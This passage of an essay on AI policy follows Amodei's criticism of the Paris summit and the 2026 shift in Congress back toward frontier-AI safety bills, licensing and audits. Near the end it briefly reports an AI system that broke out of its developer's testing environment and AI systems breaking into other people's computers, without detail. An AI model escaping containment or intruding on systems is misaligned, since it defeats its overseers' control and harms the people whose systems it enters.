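None of the three accounts fully fits Amodei. In a statement published by Anthropic four months after *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and said that keeping democracies ahead, the risks of AI, and the coming economic upheaval should have been at the top of the agenda. He cited a report in which nearly 100 experts warned that general-purpose AI could contribute to catastrophic misuse or a loss of control. More than 16 companies had promised to follow safety plans, and he wanted governments to force them to be open about those plans.

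He was blunter on the podcast *Hard Fork*. Reece (2025), a blogger, quoted him as saying that in 2026 and 2027 people would look back on the conference, and that "some people are going to look like fools".

Amodei attacked the summit on the day Vance spoke, so he is unlikely to have written his hopeful essay to suit the political mood. If the essay had encouraged governments to neglect risk, he was now trying to correct them. He had the same reasons as Altman to sound cheerful, because Anthropic needed capital and he feared China's progress at least as much as Altman did. Company heads evidently had some choice about what to say despite these pressures.

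Amodei's criticism was only a partial exception, though. His first demand was for democracies to stay ahead in AI, which Vance also wanted, at least for the United States. He also complained that governments were moving too slowly, and officials eager to build data centres could agree. His argument combined hope, rivalry and caution, and politicians could adopt the hope and rivalry without the caution.

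According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, many groups that had been enthusiastic about Bletchley Park were extremely disappointed with Paris, and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the final declaration. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also saw the summit as a missed opportunity, but they welcomed its move away from talk of existential threats. So some people wanted governments to talk less about extinction even though promises of abundance had not persuaded them. This is another common cause, and it comes from critics focused on AI's present harms, who have little sympathy for the essays.

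### How far policy had swung back by December 2026

Congress never fully joined the turn from safety to opportunity. On 1 July 2025, three weeks before the Action Plan, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That autumn, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, who had led the 2023 hearing together, proposed requiring government testing of the most powerful models before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasted this requirement with the voluntary promises companies had made until then.

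In January 2026, Amodei still thought that opportunity was driving political decisions and that the danger was growing. Within months, policy had begun to change. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a safety bill for advanced models passed in Illinois, a White House order on AI security, and a draft federal law from a Republican and a Democrat, all within a few weeks.

The Hugging Face breach in July added to the pressure. When Representative Lori Trahan introduced her FRONTIER Act that month, her Republican colleague Erin Houchin supported it by pointing to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week", according to Rep. Trahan's office. A few days later, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for ways to control the speed of AI research.

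Congress was slow to turn concern about AI into law. In September, Kennedy, who had imagined the "berserk wing" in 2023, prepared a bill for an AI kill switch, Hawley had a safety bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that none of the three proposals had a date for a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, wrote that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to schedule one. Ten days later, Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, still found little agreement about what to do.

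By December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. A White House group called the SI Force had also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

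Licences, tests and independent audits, the three measures Altman proposed in 2023, were therefore all under discussion again. The administration had repealed Biden's order on its first day, but it was now using a form of the prior approval that Altman had told the Senate would be disastrous.

This reversal also tests the three accounts. Amodei published his long warning in January 2026, before the new bills, and politicians quoted it, which could support the view that the essays led policy in 2025. But he had given governments much the same warning in Paris a year earlier, with little effect. By summer 2026 the evidence had changed, and Houchin based her case on a system that had escaped rather than on anything an executive had written.

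The second account fits some of what the company heads did. Altman endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, well after legislators had begun writing stricter bills. Similarly, he had turned against prior approval after Trump came to power. The account fits the employees less well, since they asked for controls more than a month before Altman did.

The common causes of 2025 remained. Trump was president, China was a rival, and AI companies needed enormous sums of money. These pressures could push policy towards opportunity while the dangers seemed remote, but they could not keep it there once AI systems had begun breaking into other people's computers.
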